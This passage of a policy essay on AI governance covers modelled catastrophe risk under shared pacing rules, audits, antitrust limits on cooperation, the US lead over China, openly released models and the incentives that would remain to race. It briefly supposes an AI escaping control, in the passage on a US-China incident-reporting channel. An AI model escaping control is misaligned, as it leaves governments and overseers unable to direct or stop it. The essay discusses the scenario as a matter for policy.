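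Under a common rule, risk becomes very low only if capability research almost completely stops. The companies use just 0.06% of their computing power for it, and they finish within 69 months partly because their total computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold in that time. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. That is still a large improvement, and governments are more likely to accept a one-year delay than a four-year one.

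If one company adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord and finds that it would not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's setup, since the Accord leaves companies free to choose their speed. His result on audits is more informative. If audits led every company to raise safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing faster. The calculation doesn't include the possibility that an auditor finds a dangerous fault and persuades a company to stop.

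### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. If the three largest AI companies privately agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer and might pay more, much as they would under a cartel. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

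US antitrust law already leaves some room for developers to cooperate. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and work on standards, rather than condemning them automatically. He suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is easy to make for a shared test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but harder for a shared release date, which might protect the public, profits or both. Developers could avoid much of the problem if the government set the pace, because they would be following the law rather than an agreement with rivals.

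But the US government has refused to slow AI down. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked in June for Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are building, but Trump could veto a bill. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

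A federal law could also weaken existing rules by stopping states from enforcing their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework OpenAI proposed in June because it describes this power in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors needed to make federal rules work. If Congress passed such a law, the state rules might disappear years before anything replaced them. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

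### The lead over China

An American rule would not bind Chinese developers. Unless China slowed down too, the rule could delay American companies by no more than their lead before China caught up. Suppose the American companies are eight months ahead and a rule halves their speed while China continues at full speed. The gap would shrink by half a month every month, so China would catch up after 16 months. By then the Americans would have made eight months of progress instead of 16, a delay of eight months. If the rule slowed them by only a fifth, China would take 40 months to catch up, but the total delay would still be eight months.

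In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan falls short because he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

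Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can preserve its lead in other ways. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and protecting models better against theft. If such measures also halved China's speed in the example, the gap would stop closing. But they might also make China less willing to cooperate. The main disagreement between the two approaches is over how much safety research could achieve in a year or two. America's lead may be long enough if the necessary research takes a year, but no plausible lead would be long enough if it takes ten.

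In September the two governments agreed to begin a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. A warning that an AI has escaped could keep one country from mistaking the AI's actions for an attack by the other. But the channel doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Amodei warns that any agreement must deal with secret cheating. The risk of being caught matters between governments, as it does between companies, but governments are much less likely to let foreign inspectors watch a training run.

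### Openly released models and newcomers

Openly released models make a common rule harder to maintain. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can build another model from them, and no evaluator can make every user wait 90 days. A rule can still stop a large developer from publishing weights before the model has passed safety tests, but only where governments have authority over that developer.

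Gan finds that openness could in principle have the opposite effect. In his model, if every company immediately published every discovery that made its AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, and the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. He doesn't present full openness as a practical plan, because real companies publish late and keep their most valuable discoveries to themselves, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

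A rule's trigger determines which newcomers it covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposes applying frontier rules to companies rather than models, for example once a company's annual spending on AI research or computing power passes a set amount. This would cover a large developer's internal research even if the developer hadn't released a model. But it could miss a small company that reached the frontier cheaply by building on an open model, so governments might need a second trigger based on what a model can do.

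The effect on small companies also bears on the charge that rules protect incumbents. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, claims that Amodei's plan would put the fate of American AI in the hands of auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The article doesn't show that Anthropic would control their findings, but an evaluator that depends on a company or its investors for money has a conflict of interest. A law could have the government choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers.

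Amodei replies to the charge that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he points out that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. This answers the complaint that a start-up couldn't afford the paperwork. But a rule that makes all the frontier companies wait equally long keeps them in the same order, which suits the leader and might lead a close follower to object.

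### Which pressures would remain?

Embedded evaluators would ease the pressure to race by letting a developer learn whether its rivals had really slowed down. A compulsory waiting period would also ease it, since no company would fall behind by testing a new model before deploying it. These measures would help most among a few American companies that already say they would slow down together.

Common rules would do much less to reduce the reward for winning. Developers would still want to reach each checkpoint first, and might put more effort into whatever the rules didn't measure. If the threshold depended on perplexity, for instance, they could concentrate on improving step-by-step reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture. A company could also use a compulsory wait to prepare its next training run instead of improving safety, unless evaluators checked how it used the time.

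Developers would also still bear only part of the harm they risk. Amodei wants them to remain legally liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they followed the new rules. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent damage it could be made to pay for, such as a cyberattack on a few hospitals. It is much less effective against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay more than it has. Preventing such a catastrophe depends on somebody having the power to stop a model beforehand and understanding it well enough to know when to do so.
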